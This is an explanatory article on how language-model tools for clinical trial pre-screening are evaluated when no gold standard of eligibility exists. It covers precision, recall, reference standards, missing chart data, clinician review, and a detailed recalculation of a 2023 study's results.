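# Evaluating medical AI without a gold standard: clinician review as the reference for precision and recall

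## Trial pre-screening and the measures used to judge it

A clinical trial tests a treatment on volunteers who fit its written eligibility criteria. A person must meet every inclusion criterion to join, and any one exclusion criterion keeps a person out. Nurses, doctors and research coordinators (the staff who run a trial day to day) have mostly checked patients against these criteria by reading medical records. Researchers now also use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for this task. No independent test establishes who is eligible, so researchers evaluate a model by comparing its answers with those of clinicians.

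### From a doctor's idea to an enrolled patient

*Improving Patient Pre-screening for Clinical Trials* (den Hamer, Schoor and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps a doctor takes to find a trial for a patient. First, the doctor searches a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov, filtering by disease, age, sex and country. The second step is pre-screening, in which the doctor or hospital staff compare the patient's medical history with the criteria of each remaining trial. Finally, the doctor picks a trial. The trial's own team then has the patient sign a consent form and attend a screening visit, where staff run the tests that the trial protocol requires. Patients who pass can enroll.

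Pre-screening ends and screening begins when the patient gives consent. Before then, *Screening for Research Studies*, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), allows staff to read existing records, scans and pathology reports and ask a few basic questions, but not to draw blood or carry out full eligibility testing. *Screening Tests Prior to Study Enrollment* (1998), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), similarly allows investigators to use the result of a test the patient would have had anyway, but requires consent for any procedure they perform solely to decide eligibility. A human or AI pre-screener therefore works with whatever is already in the patient's file.

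Researchers use the terms "pre-screening" and "screening" more loosely than the regulations do. In *Matching Patients to Accelerate Clinical Trials (MPACT)*, a software project for cancer trials, "prescreening" means making a shortlist from a few facts such as cancer stage and prior therapy, and "screening" covers checking the criteria against the health record. Many other researchers would call that record check pre-screening.

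Pre-screening takes a lot of reading. Hospital staff interviewed for *Applied Practice and Possible Leverage Points for Information Technology Support* reported 10 to 28 inclusion criteria and 10 to 28 exclusion criteria per study. The 146 trials that den Hamer and colleagues collected had 4,135 criteria in total, about 28 each. Reported screening times vary widely. Research nurses in *Recruitment principles and strategies for supportive care research in pediatric oncology* screened about 25 patients in 56 minutes a day, or roughly two minutes each. Coordinators at a Texas university hospital put the average at about 20 minutes per patient, according to *Translating evidence into practice* (Syed, Hamidi and colleagues, 2026). In an emergency department, coordinators spent 38.5% of their working time on electronic screening, and 25.6% once they had an automated system to help, according to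 *A Real-Time Automated Patient Screening System for Clinical Trials Eligibility*.

Eligibility at pre-screening is provisional, and most patients who pass never join the trial. Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, compared an AI screening tool with manual screening for a heart failure trial and published the results in February 2025. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham tool streamlines heart trial enrollment*, the tool screened 2,242 patients and found 458 eligible, of whom 35 enrolled. Staff screening manually reviewed 2,234, found 284 eligible and enrolled 19. In both groups, more than nine in ten of the patients found eligible did not enroll.

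### One patient, one trial, one criterion

*Cohort Discovery* (Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), a survey of language models in trial recruitment, calls a search patient-centric when a patient or doctor looks through many trials for one person, and trial-centric when a trial team looks through a hospital database for people who suit one trial. Both kinds of search require a yes-or-no decision about each patient-trial pair, but the text to be read differs a good deal. TrialGPT, an open-source system from 2024, was originally patient-centric and matched a clinician's summary of one patient to trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. Syed and colleagues wanted a trial-centric search for candidates for a single trial in psychosis related to Alzheimer's disease, and had to rebuild the system to read the notes from 308 visits by 149 patients.

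Each such decision rests on smaller ones about single criteria. Suppose a heart failure trial has just three:

- Inclusion: aged 50 or over.
- Inclusion: an ejection fraction (the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out at each beat) of 40% or lower.
- Exclusion: dialysis in the past three months.

Ghosh and colleagues combine the three judgements with a rule. A patient who meets any exclusion criterion is ineligible. If she meets none but fails an inclusion criterion, the trial is irrelevant to her. Otherwise she is eligible. Ruth, an invented patient, is 67. A heart scan last spring put her ejection fraction at 35%, and her notes don't mention dialysis, so she is eligible. If she had been on dialysis last month, she would be ineligible whatever her scan showed. If her ejection fraction were 55% and she were not on dialysis, she would fall under "irrelevant", which most people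 would call not eligible.

The rule accepts only yes or no for each criterion, but a patient's records don't always support either answer. Ruth's notes don't mention dialysis, and a reader will probably take that as a no. If they didn't mention her ejection fraction, neither yes nor no would be a safe answer. For such cases, den Hamer and colleagues let their model answer "unknown".

Small errors on single criteria also add up when the criteria are combined into a decision about a whole trial. If a model judges each criterion correctly 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all 20 criteria right for only about 54% of patients who are eligible for a 20-criterion trial (0.97 multiplied by itself 20 times). A single mistake can exclude an eligible patient. The model is more likely to be right about an ineligible patient who fails several criteria, because it needs to spot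 only one of the failures. Real mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, so the drop should be smaller in practice. One system that Ghosh and colleagues describe, tested on six stroke trials, scored 0.91 out of 1 on single criteria and 0.81 on whole trials. Scores for criteria and scores for trials therefore measure different things, even when they have the same name.

### Counting right and wrong answers

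A yes-or-no answer can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. A true positive is an eligible patient whom the model flags as eligible, and a false positive is an ineligible patient whom it flags. A true negative is an ineligible patient whom it rejects, and a false negative is an eligible patient whom it rejects. Syed and colleagues got these counts for their 149 patients:

| | Actually eligible | Actually ineligible |
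|---|---|---|
| Model: eligible | 9 true positives | 3 false positives |
| Model: ineligible | 2 false negatives | 135 true negatives |

Four measures come out of the table.

- Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 9/12 = 75%. This is the share of flagged patients who were eligible. Medicine calls it positive predictive value.
- Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 9/11 = 82%. This is the share of eligible patients whom the model found. Medicine calls it sensitivity.
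- Specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives) = 135/138 = 98%. This is the share of ineligible patients whom the model rejected.
- Prevalence = (true positives + false negatives) / all patients = 11/149 = 7%. This describes the group of patients and has nothing to do with the model.

Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 97% here and sounds splendid. But a program that rejected everybody would score 93%, because so few patients were eligible. Precision and recall leave the 135 true negatives out of the sum, which is why they are more informative when eligible patients are scarce. They are also shakier. Recall here depends on eleven people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 95%. One more missed patient would have brought it down to 73%. (The model was Mistral 7B, a small open one that came out in 2023, so the numbers are no guide to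 what current models can do. They serve well enough as arithmetic.)

### Why recall usually comes first

Staff have a good chance of catching a false positive when they check the chart before phoning the patient or, failing that, at the screening visit. Nobody normally rechecks the patients the model rejected, so a false negative usually goes uncorrected, and the doctor never discusses that treatment option with the patient. den Hamer and colleagues therefore treat recall at the level of whole trials as the critical measure and explicitly prioritize it over saving time.

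That argument is strongest in the patient-centric direction. A trial team that needs 30 people and has 300 eligible candidates loses little by overlooking a few, although the people it overlooks may be worse off. Few teams are in that position. Ghosh and colleagues cite estimates, most of them now rather old, that 80% of trials fail to recruit the patients they need on time.

People screening by hand often have higher precision than recall. Syed and colleagues compared the model with a human trial screener on the 55 patients the model had scored as moderate or strong matches, who included all eleven eligible patients. The screener's recall was 36% and precision 80%, which corresponds to four eligible patients found and one false alarm. The model found nine, with three false alarms. Finding five more eligible patients seems worth reviewing two more ineligible patients' charts.

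How much precision to give up for higher recall depends on how much staff time a wasted chart takes. The number of charts that staff must open to find one eligible patient is 1 divided by the precision. At 75% precision that is 1.3 charts, or about 27 minutes at 20 minutes a chart. Syed and colleagues counted a patient as a match at a score of 2 or more, and both eligible patients whom the model missed had scored about 1.7. If they had flagged all 55 patients, recall would have been 100% and precision 20%, so staff would have opened five charts and spent 100 minutes for each eligible patient. Without a model, staff would have had to read all 149 charts to find the eleven eligible patients, or about four and a half hours for each. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without the prevalence, which is the precision staff would get by opening charts at random. Precision also falls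 as eligible patients become rarer, even if recall and specificity stay the same.

### Gold standard, reference standard, ground truth

These calculations assume that the table's column headings are accurate. Medicine has terms for the source of those headings, but people use these terms inconsistently.

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, defines the reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition in question. In its terms, a gold standard would be a reference standard that makes no errors. Every study of accuracy has a reference standard, but it is uncertain whether any has a gold standard.

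The phrase "gold standard" dates from when markets valued a currency against a fixed quantity of gold. Brodsky and Lichtenstein (2020), in *The Gold Standard and the Pyrite Principle*, link its spread through the social sciences to a 1979 medical editorial about the lack of a gold standard for measuring patient compliance. Claassen (2005), in *The gold standard*, suspects that the Olympic Games are partly responsible for a later shift in its meaning, since they lead people to think of a gold medal. Claassen describes the "standard" as only the recognised test of the day that new tests have to be compared with.

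Practising doctors mostly use "gold standard" to mean the best test available under reasonable conditions, as Cardoso, Pereira and colleagues (2014) define it in *What is gold standard and what is ground truth?* They add that no perfect gold standard exists in practice. The statistical ideal is far stricter, requiring 100% sensitivity and 100% specificity. Because a gold standard in the doctors' sense can be imperfect, it can stop being accepted as one. Doctors long treated surgery as the gold standard for diagnosing endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. Recent guidelines from two professional societies no longer do, partly because imaging has improved and partly because surgeons miss lesions too (Deslandes, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *The problem with the 'truth'*). A study that scored a new scan against surgery would have counted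 lesions that the scan found and the surgeons missed as errors by the scan.

"Ground truth" is the most confusing of the three terms because it suggests established fact. Cardoso and colleagues use it for reference values that rest on consensus and that nobody has checked or can check, which makes it weaker than a gold standard. Deslandes and colleagues describe ground truth in AI research as the reference standard used to label a model's training data. If a radiologist labelled the scans, the radiologist's opinion is the ground truth, including any mistakes.

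Researchers on trial matching use the term "gold standard" loosely, as others do. Syed and colleagues apply it to their reviewers' decisions, and *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* (2026) applies it to its manual assessment. By the definitions in STARD 2015, both are reference standards, possibly very good ones. den Hamer and colleagues were more careful. They wrote that no gold standard existed for their task, and had a licensed medical professional review the model's output instead. Their results table still has a column headed "Actual eligible", because none of the four measures can be calculated without judgments of who is eligible, which someone has to supply.

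## Why eligibility has no gold standard

A hospital has no source that correctly shows, for every patient, whether they were eligible for a trial. It records which patients joined, which ones its research staff picked out and which ones passed the screening visit. It also has the written criteria, which anyone could in principle apply to a chart. These sources mostly fail on the same patients, the eligible ones whom nobody pursued. If any one of them were right for every patient, researchers could score a model against it and would not need clinicians to review the cases.

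### Enrolment records

Enrolment records take little effort to use. According to Ghosh and colleagues, many teams test their systems on private data from clinics that record who took part in past trials.

Ni, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the efficiency of trial-patient matching*, checked how well a list of enrolled patients works as a reference. They built a program for Cincinnati Children's Hospital that compared the words in patients' diagnoses and notes with the words in each trial's criteria, then ranked the patients for each trial. They ran it on 55 cancer trials and all 215 patients who had cancer treatment there between December 2009 and October 2011. Of these, 127 had joined at least one of the trials, giving 169 enrolments as the reference. An oncologist working down the program's ranking would have had to read an average of 24 charts per trial to reach everyone who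 had enrolled, compared with 163 after a simple filter on age, sex and dates. Precision was 12.6%. Recall was 100%, but only because the calculation assumed the oncologist would keep reading until they had found every enrolled patient.

Ni and colleagues suspected that this precision figure was too low. For each of ten randomly chosen trials, they took the program's top candidates, twice as many as had enrolled, for a total of 76 patient-trial pairs. Twenty-nine of the 76 had enrolled, a precision of 0.38. An oncologist then read the patients' notes and judged 34 of the same 76 pairs eligible, a precision of 0.45. In one trial that had enrolled nine patients, the program listed 18, and the oncologist judged all nine enrolled patients and two others eligible.

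The oncologist judged that the five additional patients met the criteria, but they never enrolled. Ni and colleagues point out that enrolment depends on factors outside the criteria, such as a family's preference for a particular treatment, for care at home over a hospital stay, or for a pill over an infusion. Somebody also has to notice the patient and offer the trial. So although enrolment is good evidence that a patient was eligible, patients who did not enrol may have been eligible too.

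The gap between 0.38 and 0.45 depends on five patients and one oncologist, so its exact size is unreliable. It is probably smaller than it would be in other fields, because childhood cancer is close to the best case for using enrolment as the reference for eligibility. Ni and colleagues cite a trial participation rate of more than 90% among cancer patients under five, and write that almost all eligible families accept. Kern (2026), in *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity*, reports that among cancer patients in general, 55% to 80% of those invited agree, and fewer than 8% of eligible patients enrol. The Mass General Brigham tool described earlier would have a precision of 8% if scored against enrolment, which mostly reflects how hard it is to recruit for a heart failure trial.

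Of the 42 pairs the oncologist rejected, four concerned newly diagnosed patients who got standard treatment because they were likely to survive with it. That may be a good reason not to offer a trial, but it seems more like a treatment decision than a failed eligibility criterion.

### Screening by research staff

A hospital could treat its staff's routine trial-screening decisions as the reference. Syed and colleagues could check the effect of doing this because they had a separate reference for their 149 patients. Two reviewers from a team of three independently assessed each patient, and the principal investigator decided when they disagreed. The team consisted of two physicians working in informatics and a research informaticist with a doctorate in public health. This process identified 11 eligible patients. As the previous section described, the trial's own screener found 4 of them and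 the model found 9.

If the screener's list had been the reference, the model's precision would have been at most 42% instead of 75%, because the screener accepted five patients and the model flagged 12. At least five eligible patients that the model flagged would have counted as false positives. Syed and colleagues think that screeners who are short of time and unsure tend to leave out borderline cases.

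The 4-against-9 result is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 15% to 65% for the screener and starts at 52% for the model, so the two overlap. The comparison also covered only the 55 patients whom the model had scored 1 or higher. All 11 eligible patients happened to be among them, so the selection hid no misses. If the model had scored an eligible patient below 1, that patient would have been left out of the comparison and the miss would not have lowered the model's measured recall.

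The principal investigator who settled the disagreements had also treated all 149 patients. Knowing the cases well probably made the doctor's reference more accurate, but it is less suitable for judging a model that had only the notes. If the doctor remembered something from an appointment and never wrote it down, the model could be marked wrong for missing a fact it had no way to find.

Several screeners may do better than one. In *Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification*, Krückel, Fasching and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT and four doctors at a German university hospital to match the same patients to trials. The 124 patients came from one month of the breast tumour board, a meeting at which specialists plan treatment. The researchers invented six trials with five criteria each, and two experienced doctors determined beforehand which patients qualified for which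 trials. They found 19 eligible patients. Together, the four screening doctors found 18 of the 19.

Individually, the doctors did much worse. Two patients qualified for one of the trials. Both specialists and one junior doctor found both patients, but the other junior doctor found neither. Five patients qualified for another trial, and no doctor found more than three. Counting repeats, the four doctors also accepted 16 patient-trial pairs that the reference rejected, and one junior doctor accepted seven of these in a single trial. Pooling all the "yes" answers would therefore have found nearly all the eligible patients but also included all the false alarms. The doctors all had the same one-page summary and five short criteria, so missing paperwork can't explain why they differed.

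The two doctors who set the reference later rechecked every case where ChatGPT or one of the four gave a different answer. This is a sensible way to catch slips, but it made the reference depend partly on the answers it was used to judge, and the doctors would not have rechecked a mistake that everyone made.

### The screening visit

The formal screening visit is the strongest candidate for a gold standard because staff learn things there that no chart contains. The visit also overturns many earlier decisions. Kern puts the failure rate at about 25% among patients who reach formal screening for phase I cancer trials, the first tests of a new drug in people.

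The weakness of the screening visit is that only patients whom someone has put forward get one. In *Feasibility of EHR-based prescreening for an adjuvant breast cancer trial* (2026), a health system's database query of 829 breast cancer patients returned 123 candidates, and staff reviewed the charts of those 123. The other 706 went no further, so if the query wrongly dropped someone, no visit would reveal it. Researchers can estimate how many eligible patients the query missed by reviewing a sample of those it rejected, but that estimate again relies on chart review. Inviting hundreds of apparently ineligible people in for blood tests and scans, just to confirm that they are ineligible, would be expensive and hard to justify to them.

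A visit also checks eligibility at a later date than pre-screening does. One of Kern's criteria, for a hypothetical pancreatic cancer trial, is a creatinine level (a blood measure of kidney function) of at most 1.5 mg/dL. A patient whose last result was 1.4 but who has 1.7 at the visit fails screening, even though a pre-screener who passed the chart read it correctly. Counting every failed visit as a false positive would therefore count some changes in patients' health as pre-screening errors.

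### What the written criteria leave open

Even a careful reader cannot always determine eligibility from a trial's criteria, because the criteria can differ between documents. *Computational Framework for Structuring and Analyzing Clinical Trial Criteria* (2025) compared hospitals' internal protocol documents with the public summaries on ClinicalTrials.gov and found that they often differ significantly, with more detailed conditions in the internal version. A patient can therefore be eligible according to the summary, which most matching software reads, and ineligible according to the protocol.

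The wording of eligibility criteria can also leave room for judgment. Syed and colleagues were screening for ADEPT-4, a trial in people who have psychosis with Alzheimer's disease. According to the summary by Alzheimer Europe (2026), the trial excludes patients whose psychotic symptoms are "primarily attributable" to another condition. That is easy to apply to schizophrenia, but harder when an elderly patient has signs of both Alzheimer's and Lewy body disease, another dementia that often causes hallucinations, because a doctor has to judge which disease is mainly responsible. Two of the model's three false positives were patients with Lewy body disease whom it had misclassified as Alzheimer's cases. Those may well have been plain mistakes, but Syed and colleagues also partly blame inconsistently worded criteria, which they say create uncertainty for human reviewers too.

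Cragg, McMahon and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical trial recruiters’ experiences working with trial eligibility criteria*, surveyed 823 recruiters in the UK. Of these, 79% had found problems with the eligibility criteria in some of their trials and a further 9% in most. Two thirds of those who described the problems mentioned unclear meaning. Among recruiters who had met problems, 40% said these had led to wrong exclusions and 27% to wrong inclusions. Recruiters who had met problems were probably more likely to answer the survey, so the percentages may be too high. Even if the true figures were half as large, there would still be considerable confusion among the people whose decisions a model is supposed to match.

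Recruiters also disagree about how binding the eligibility criteria are. In interviews about SPARE, a British bladder cancer trial, *Key issues in recruitment to randomised controlled trials with very different interventions* found that some recruiters saw room for interpretation, in consultation with the main trial team, while others thought the criteria were fixed. Two recruiters could therefore disagree about whether the same patient is eligible without either misreading the criteria. *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (2025) concludes that requiring a match on every criterion often excludes patients who may still be eligible in practice.

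Some eligibility criteria depend on a particular person's judgment. In *Exploring the feasibility of using real-world data*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried to re-create an Alzheimer's drug trial from the health records of a Florida research network. Of the trial's 36 criteria, a computer could not check 11 at all and could check 7 only in part. One of them allows abnormal laboratory values if they are "judged not clinically significant by the investigator". The investigator's opinion determines whether a patient meets this criterion, so a different clinician who reads the chart a year later, however expert, can only guess what the investigator would have decided. Another criterion excludes patients who are unwilling or unable to meet the study's requirements. Chen and colleagues had to assume that every patient met the criteria they could not check.

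This is also true outside Alzheimer's trials. *Eligibility Criteria of Randomized Clinical Trials in Critical Care Medicine* (2025) treats the physician's opinion as a recognised type of exclusion criterion. Staff also apply criteria that are not in the protocol. In *Gatekeeping in cancer clinical trials in Canada*, trial staff described limiting recruitment for complicated trials to patients they believed could understand the study information. If those decisions become the reference, a model that follows the written criteria will get a false positive for each patient the staff passed over for this reason.

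### Facts missing from the record

Clear criteria are of little use if the chart lacks the facts needed to apply them. Köpcke, Trinczek and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of data completeness in the electronic health record*, broke the criteria of 15 trials into 706 facts about a patient and looked for them in the databases of five German university hospitals. The databases had a suitable field for 55% of the facts, and on average staff had filled in those fields for 64% of patients, so about 35% of the necessary information was available. The study counted only structured fields, such as checkboxes and numbers, for patients admitted in late 2011. A language model that also reads the free-text notes would find more, but probably not everything.

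The reader therefore has to decide what a gap in the record means. Under the closed-world assumption, anything missing from the record is false, while under the open-world assumption it is unknown. *A Knowledge Engineering Primer* (2023) explains the difference with a table of foods and their allergens. If the table doesn't list gluten for peanuts, a closed-world reader concludes that peanuts are gluten-free, while an open-world reader needs an explicit entry to conclude that.

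Neither assumption works for a whole medical chart. The closed-world assumption works for dialysis, which Ruth's notes don't mention, but it would also fail her for an unrecorded ejection fraction, when more likely nobody has scanned her heart or the scan is in another hospital's files. The open-world assumption sensibly treats her ejection fraction as unknown, but it would do the same for her dialysis status and every disease her doctors didn't rule out in writing.

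The closed-world assumption also makes the result depend on whether a requirement is written as an inclusion or an exclusion criterion. Dameron, Besana and colleagues (2013), in *OWL model of clinical trial eligibility criteria compatible with partially-known information*, use the example of heart disease caused by poor blood supply. A trial can list its absence as an inclusion criterion or its presence as an exclusion criterion, and both mean the same thing. But charts usually mention the disease only when a patient has it. A closed-world program will therefore find almost nobody who meets the inclusion version, and the exclusion version will rule out nobody without a recorded diagnosis.

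Dameron and colleagues measured how much missing information matters in 286 prostate cancer cases that came before a weekly meeting of specialists at a hospital in Rennes. The form for each case had 65 fields, of which about 40 were unknown on average and at least 22 were unknown in every case. Four trials were recruiting, and every patient was missing at least one field relevant to each trial. A program that required proof of every criterion would have rejected everyone, while the specialists found 30, 23, 6 and 2 patients eligible for the four trials.

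They then wrote an open-world program that sorted patients into eligible, ineligible and undecided, and tried it on two of the trials. For the trial with 30 eligible patients, it classed nobody as eligible, 137 patients as ineligible and 149 as undecided, including all 30 eligible patients. Dameron and colleagues found that several of the patients the specialists had turned down met the written criteria but had a Gleason score (a grade of how aggressive a prostate tumour looks under the microscope) that the specialists thought too low. They added a rule requiring a score of at least 7, which cut the undecided group from 149 to 67 but excluded six of the 30 eligible patients, all of whom had a score of 6. The specialists had evidently applied an unwritten threshold to some patients and waived it for others, perhaps for good reasons that the form did not capture.

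Newer systems try to interpret gaps in a patient's record as a doctor would. *SatIR* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the record will contain anything important about the patient's condition. A language model judges how noteworthy each missing fact is, and the system counts the fact as true, false or undecided. For example, a patient recorded as having "appendicitis" can match a trial for acute appendicitis, since a doctor might leave out the word "acute", but not one for ruptured appendicitis with pus, because a doctor would have written that down. This approach is reasonable and its judgements can be inspected, but a different model or doctor might judge the same gaps differently.

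Researchers can instead leave the question open, as den Hamer and colleagues did with their answer "unknown". *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models*, which introduced TrialGPT, has a similar label for each criterion, separate from the label for criteria that do not apply to the patient. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) does something similar and also tells the model to follow any default rule stated in the question. The problem returns when researchers have to turn these answers into a yes or no for the whole trial. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), five language models judged each patient-trial pair by voting eligible, ineligible or inconclusive. The final label was "eligible" if at least three voted that way and "ineligible" otherwise. A patient with two votes for eligible and three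 for inconclusive was therefore labelled ineligible, although no judge had voted that way.

The default for undecided patients can greatly change the scores. Kern cites earlier studies in which 20% to 25% of pre-screened patients could not be classified from the available data. Suppose that out of 100 patients, 10 clearly qualify, 68 clearly don't and 22 are undecided. A model that flags the 10 and the 22 has a precision of 100% if undecided patients count as eligible, and 31% if they count as ineligible. A model that flags only the 10 has 100% precision under both rules, but its recall is 31% under the first and 100% under the second.

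Sometimes a phone call or an email would supply the missing information. Kern built a system that writes to the investigator whenever a fact is missing, and tried it on six invented cases that were undecided. The replies settled four. The other two stayed undecided because the replies contained nothing useful.

### Criteria with definite answers

Some eligibility criteria, however, don't require expert judgment, such as whether a patient is 67 or has a creatinine level above 1.5. Half of the 36 criteria that Chen and colleagues examined could be fully checked by computer. The lack of a gold standard is therefore partial, and how serious it is depends on the kinds of criteria a trial uses. The table lists the main kinds, with the share of the necessary data that Köpcke and colleagues found in structured fields.

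| Kind of criterion | Example | Is there a definite answer? | Data found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | Aged 18 to 80 | Yes | 89% each |
| Disease or symptom | Has type 2 diabetes | Usually, once a doctor has made the diagnosis | 64% |
| Laboratory or diagnostic result | Creatinine of at most 1.5 mg/dL | Yes, if someone has run the test recently | 20% |
| Medication | No blood thinners in the past month | Yes, if the medication list is complete | 6% |
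| Cause of a symptom | Psychosis not mainly due to another disease | No, a clinician has to judge | No separate figure |
| Life expectancy | Expected to live at least three months | No, it is a forecast | 0% |
| Compliance with the protocol | Able to follow the study's requirements | No, the investigator decides | 0% |

Definite criteria, such as age and sex limits, can be used to check the reference labels as well as the model. *TrialJev* (2026) trained a model on labels from TREC, a series of search-engine competitions whose assessors graded tens of thousands of patient-trial pairs. It also compared the pairs labelled eligible with the age and sex limits in the trials' registry entries. In the test set, 82 pairs broke those limits, about 2% of the pairs labelled eligible. A model that correctly rejected these patients would have been scored as wrong. A 2% error rate is tolerable for many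 purposes, but it covers only the mistakes that are easiest to detect. Labels that depended on a judgement about symptoms or fitness have no comparable check.

One definite failure is enough to exclude a patient, no matter how much other information is missing. Every one of the 286 cases in the Rennes data had gaps, but the program could still firmly reject 137 for one trial and 252 for the other. It could not firmly accept any patient for either trial, because acceptance requires an answer to every criterion. Reviewers can therefore often establish from a chart that a patient is ineligible, but hardly ever that a patient is eligible. Precision and recall, the two measures that matter most here, both depend on a count of the truly eligible patients, so they are less reliable than specificity, which depends on the ineligible ones.

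Even criteria that look definite can leave room for interpretation. The laboratory criterion in the Alzheimer's trial starts with a normal range and ends with the investigator's opinion. Kern's pancreatic cancer trial has seven criteria, nearly all numerical, but the program that applied them disagreed with the answer key on more than half of one batch of 30 test cases because it recognised only "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" and many of the cases said "pancreatic cancer". Kern treated the terms as equivalent and changed the program, after which every answer matched. Most doctors would probably do the same at pre-screening, but pancreatic cancer also includes rarer tumours that are not adenocarcinomas, so a stricter reader could have marked those cases as undecided.

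The definite criteria are also the ones that least require a language model. An ordinary database filter can remove patients of the wrong age or sex before anyone reads a note, as the one in Cincinnati did. The remaining patients' eligibility depends on the criteria in the lower rows of the table, so somebody has to read the chart and decide.

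## Clinician review of model output as the reference

No hospital record settles who is eligible, so den Hamer and colleagues treated the judgements of the licensed medical professional who reviewed their model's answers as correct. As a test of AI, their 2023 study is now mostly of historical interest, because newer models have long surpassed the one it used, text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's InstructGPT. But the published counts are detailed enough to recalculate the results, and the lack of a definitive reference remains a problem. In 2026, *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* presented its reference labels, which came from a panel of language models, "not as a clinical gold standard" but as a practical way to compare systems.

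### A pre-screening study from 2023

myTomorrows, an Amsterdam company that helps patients and doctors find experimental treatments, funded the study, and all four authors had financial ties to it. Medical professionals wrote ten invented patient profiles, each for a different disease drawn at random from the cases the company had received over the previous year. Eight of the diseases were cancers and the other two were Duchenne muscular dystrophy and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. The profiles could contain abbreviations, spelling mistakes and gaps, as real ones do.

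A search of trial registries in February 2023 returned 182 trials for the ten patients. Software could split the eligibility text of 146 of them into separate criteria, 4,135 in total, and the other 36 dropped out of the evaluation. The model then worked through each criterion in stages:

1. It decided whether the profile contained enough information to judge the criterion. den Hamer and colleagues call such a criterion "screenable".
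2. For each criterion it considered screenable, it wrote out its reasoning about whether the patient met it.
3. It converted the reasoning into one of three answers: met, not met or unknown.
4. One criterion that ruled the patient out was enough to make the patient ineligible for the trial. Otherwise the patient counted as eligible, even if some answers were "unknown".

The reviewer judged these stages separately, using a fixed rule for gaps in the profile. Anything the profile didn't mention about the patient's main disease counted as absent, except for gene mutations and protein expression. For criteria unrelated to that disease, missing information counted as unknown. Each error in the model's reasoning was classified as a faulty reasoning step, wrong or insufficient medical knowledge, or a misreading of the text.

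The model correctly judged whether a criterion was screenable in 2,994 cases (72%). It tried to answer 865 criteria that could not be judged from the profile and, by subtraction, skipped 276 that it could have answered. Of the 471 criteria it rightly attempted, it answered 341 correctly, also 72%. That leaves 130 wrong answers, but the text reports 132 reasoning errors, and the breakdown by category adds up to 136 (85 reasoning, 13 knowledge and 38 reading). Some answers may have had two errors, or there may be a counting mistake. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

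Another 442 reasoning errors were among the 865 criteria that the model should have left alone. Den Hamer and colleagues automatically counted these as faulty reasoning, because the model had reached a conclusion without the necessary information. About three quarters of all the errors in the breakdown therefore got their category from a rule.

### Recalculating the results for whole trials

The reviewer's judgements on the 146 trials give this table:

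| | Reviewer: eligible | Reviewer: ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| Model: eligible | 32 | 13 |
| Model: ineligible | 33 | 68 |

Precision is 32/45, or 0.71. Recall is 32/65, or 0.49, which den Hamer and colleagues round to 0.50, so the model alone missed about half of the trials the patients could have joined. Prevalence was 45%, far higher than the 7% in the Alzheimer's study described earlier, because the registry search had already matched trials to each patient's disease, age, sex and country. Accepting every trial would have given a precision of 0.45.

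The abstract, however, reports a recall of 1.0 with a precision of 0.71. These figures are for a workflow in which a physician rechecks every criterion the model used to rule a patient out. There were 328 of these, and 220 were wrong. If the physician corrects all 220, no eligible trial stays rejected and recall is 1.0 by definition. Den Hamer and colleagues state this assumption but did not test it, and they call the rate at which professionals overlook wrong exclusions a major question for future research.

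A fairly small physician error rate would noticeably change recall. The 220 wrong exclusions were spread over 101 rejected trials, about two per trial. If each of the 33 missed trials had two, and the physician corrected 90% of wrong exclusions, both would be corrected in 81% of those trials. About 27 of the 33 would then be recovered, and recall would be about 0.9.

The precision of 0.71 doesn't fit the workflow either, because it is the model's precision before the physician does anything. Restoring the 33 missed trials gives 65 true positives and 13 false positives, for a precision of 65/78, or 0.83.

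The precision of 0.83 is an upper bound. The model could have rejected an ineligible trial for a wrong reason while missing the right one, and when the physician struck out the wrong reason, the trial would become a new false positive. The model overlooked 43 criteria that should have ruled a patient out. At least 13 of them belong to the 13 false positives already in the table, so at most 30 more trials could become false positives this way, which would lower precision to 65/108, or 0.60. The range of 0.60 to 0.83 can't be narrowed further from the published totals. The reported 0.71 falls within it, but was probably just carried over from the model's own precision, which it matches exactly.

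The software could not process 36 of the 182 trials, which is 20%, though den Hamer and colleagues put the share at around 30%. In practice a physician would have to read these trials in full. At the average of 28 criteria per trial, that adds about 1,000 criteria to the 328, so the physician would check roughly 26% of all criteria, and the claimed saving would shrink from 90% to about 74%. Den Hamer and colleagues do warn that the 90% doesn't translate directly into workload. If the 36 trials had the same share of eligible ones as the rest, about 16 more eligible trials would be missing from the table, and the model's own recall would be 0.40.

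Den Hamer and colleagues refer to "a licensed medical professional", in the singular, without giving a profession, specialty or years of experience. They don't mention whether this person had also written the profiles or worked for the company. They report no second reviewer and therefore no measure of agreement. They describe no blinding, and a person who reviews a model's output necessarily sees its answer, which may bias their judgement towards it. However, they published the profiles and the manual evaluations, so anyone can check the reviewer's work, which many studies don't allow.

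Incomplete reporting was normal at the time. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies in which people had judged a model's output. Of these, 41 reported that the evaluation was blinded, 20 reported that it was not, and 80 gave no information about blinding.

### Four ways to use a clinician's time

Researchers mostly use one of four designs, or a mixture. In output review, a clinician marks the model's answers right or wrong. In blind labelling, the clinician decides each case without seeing the model's answer. In correction of pre-filled answers, the clinician changes only the wrong ones. In adjudication, a further reviewer judges only the cases on which earlier judgements differ.

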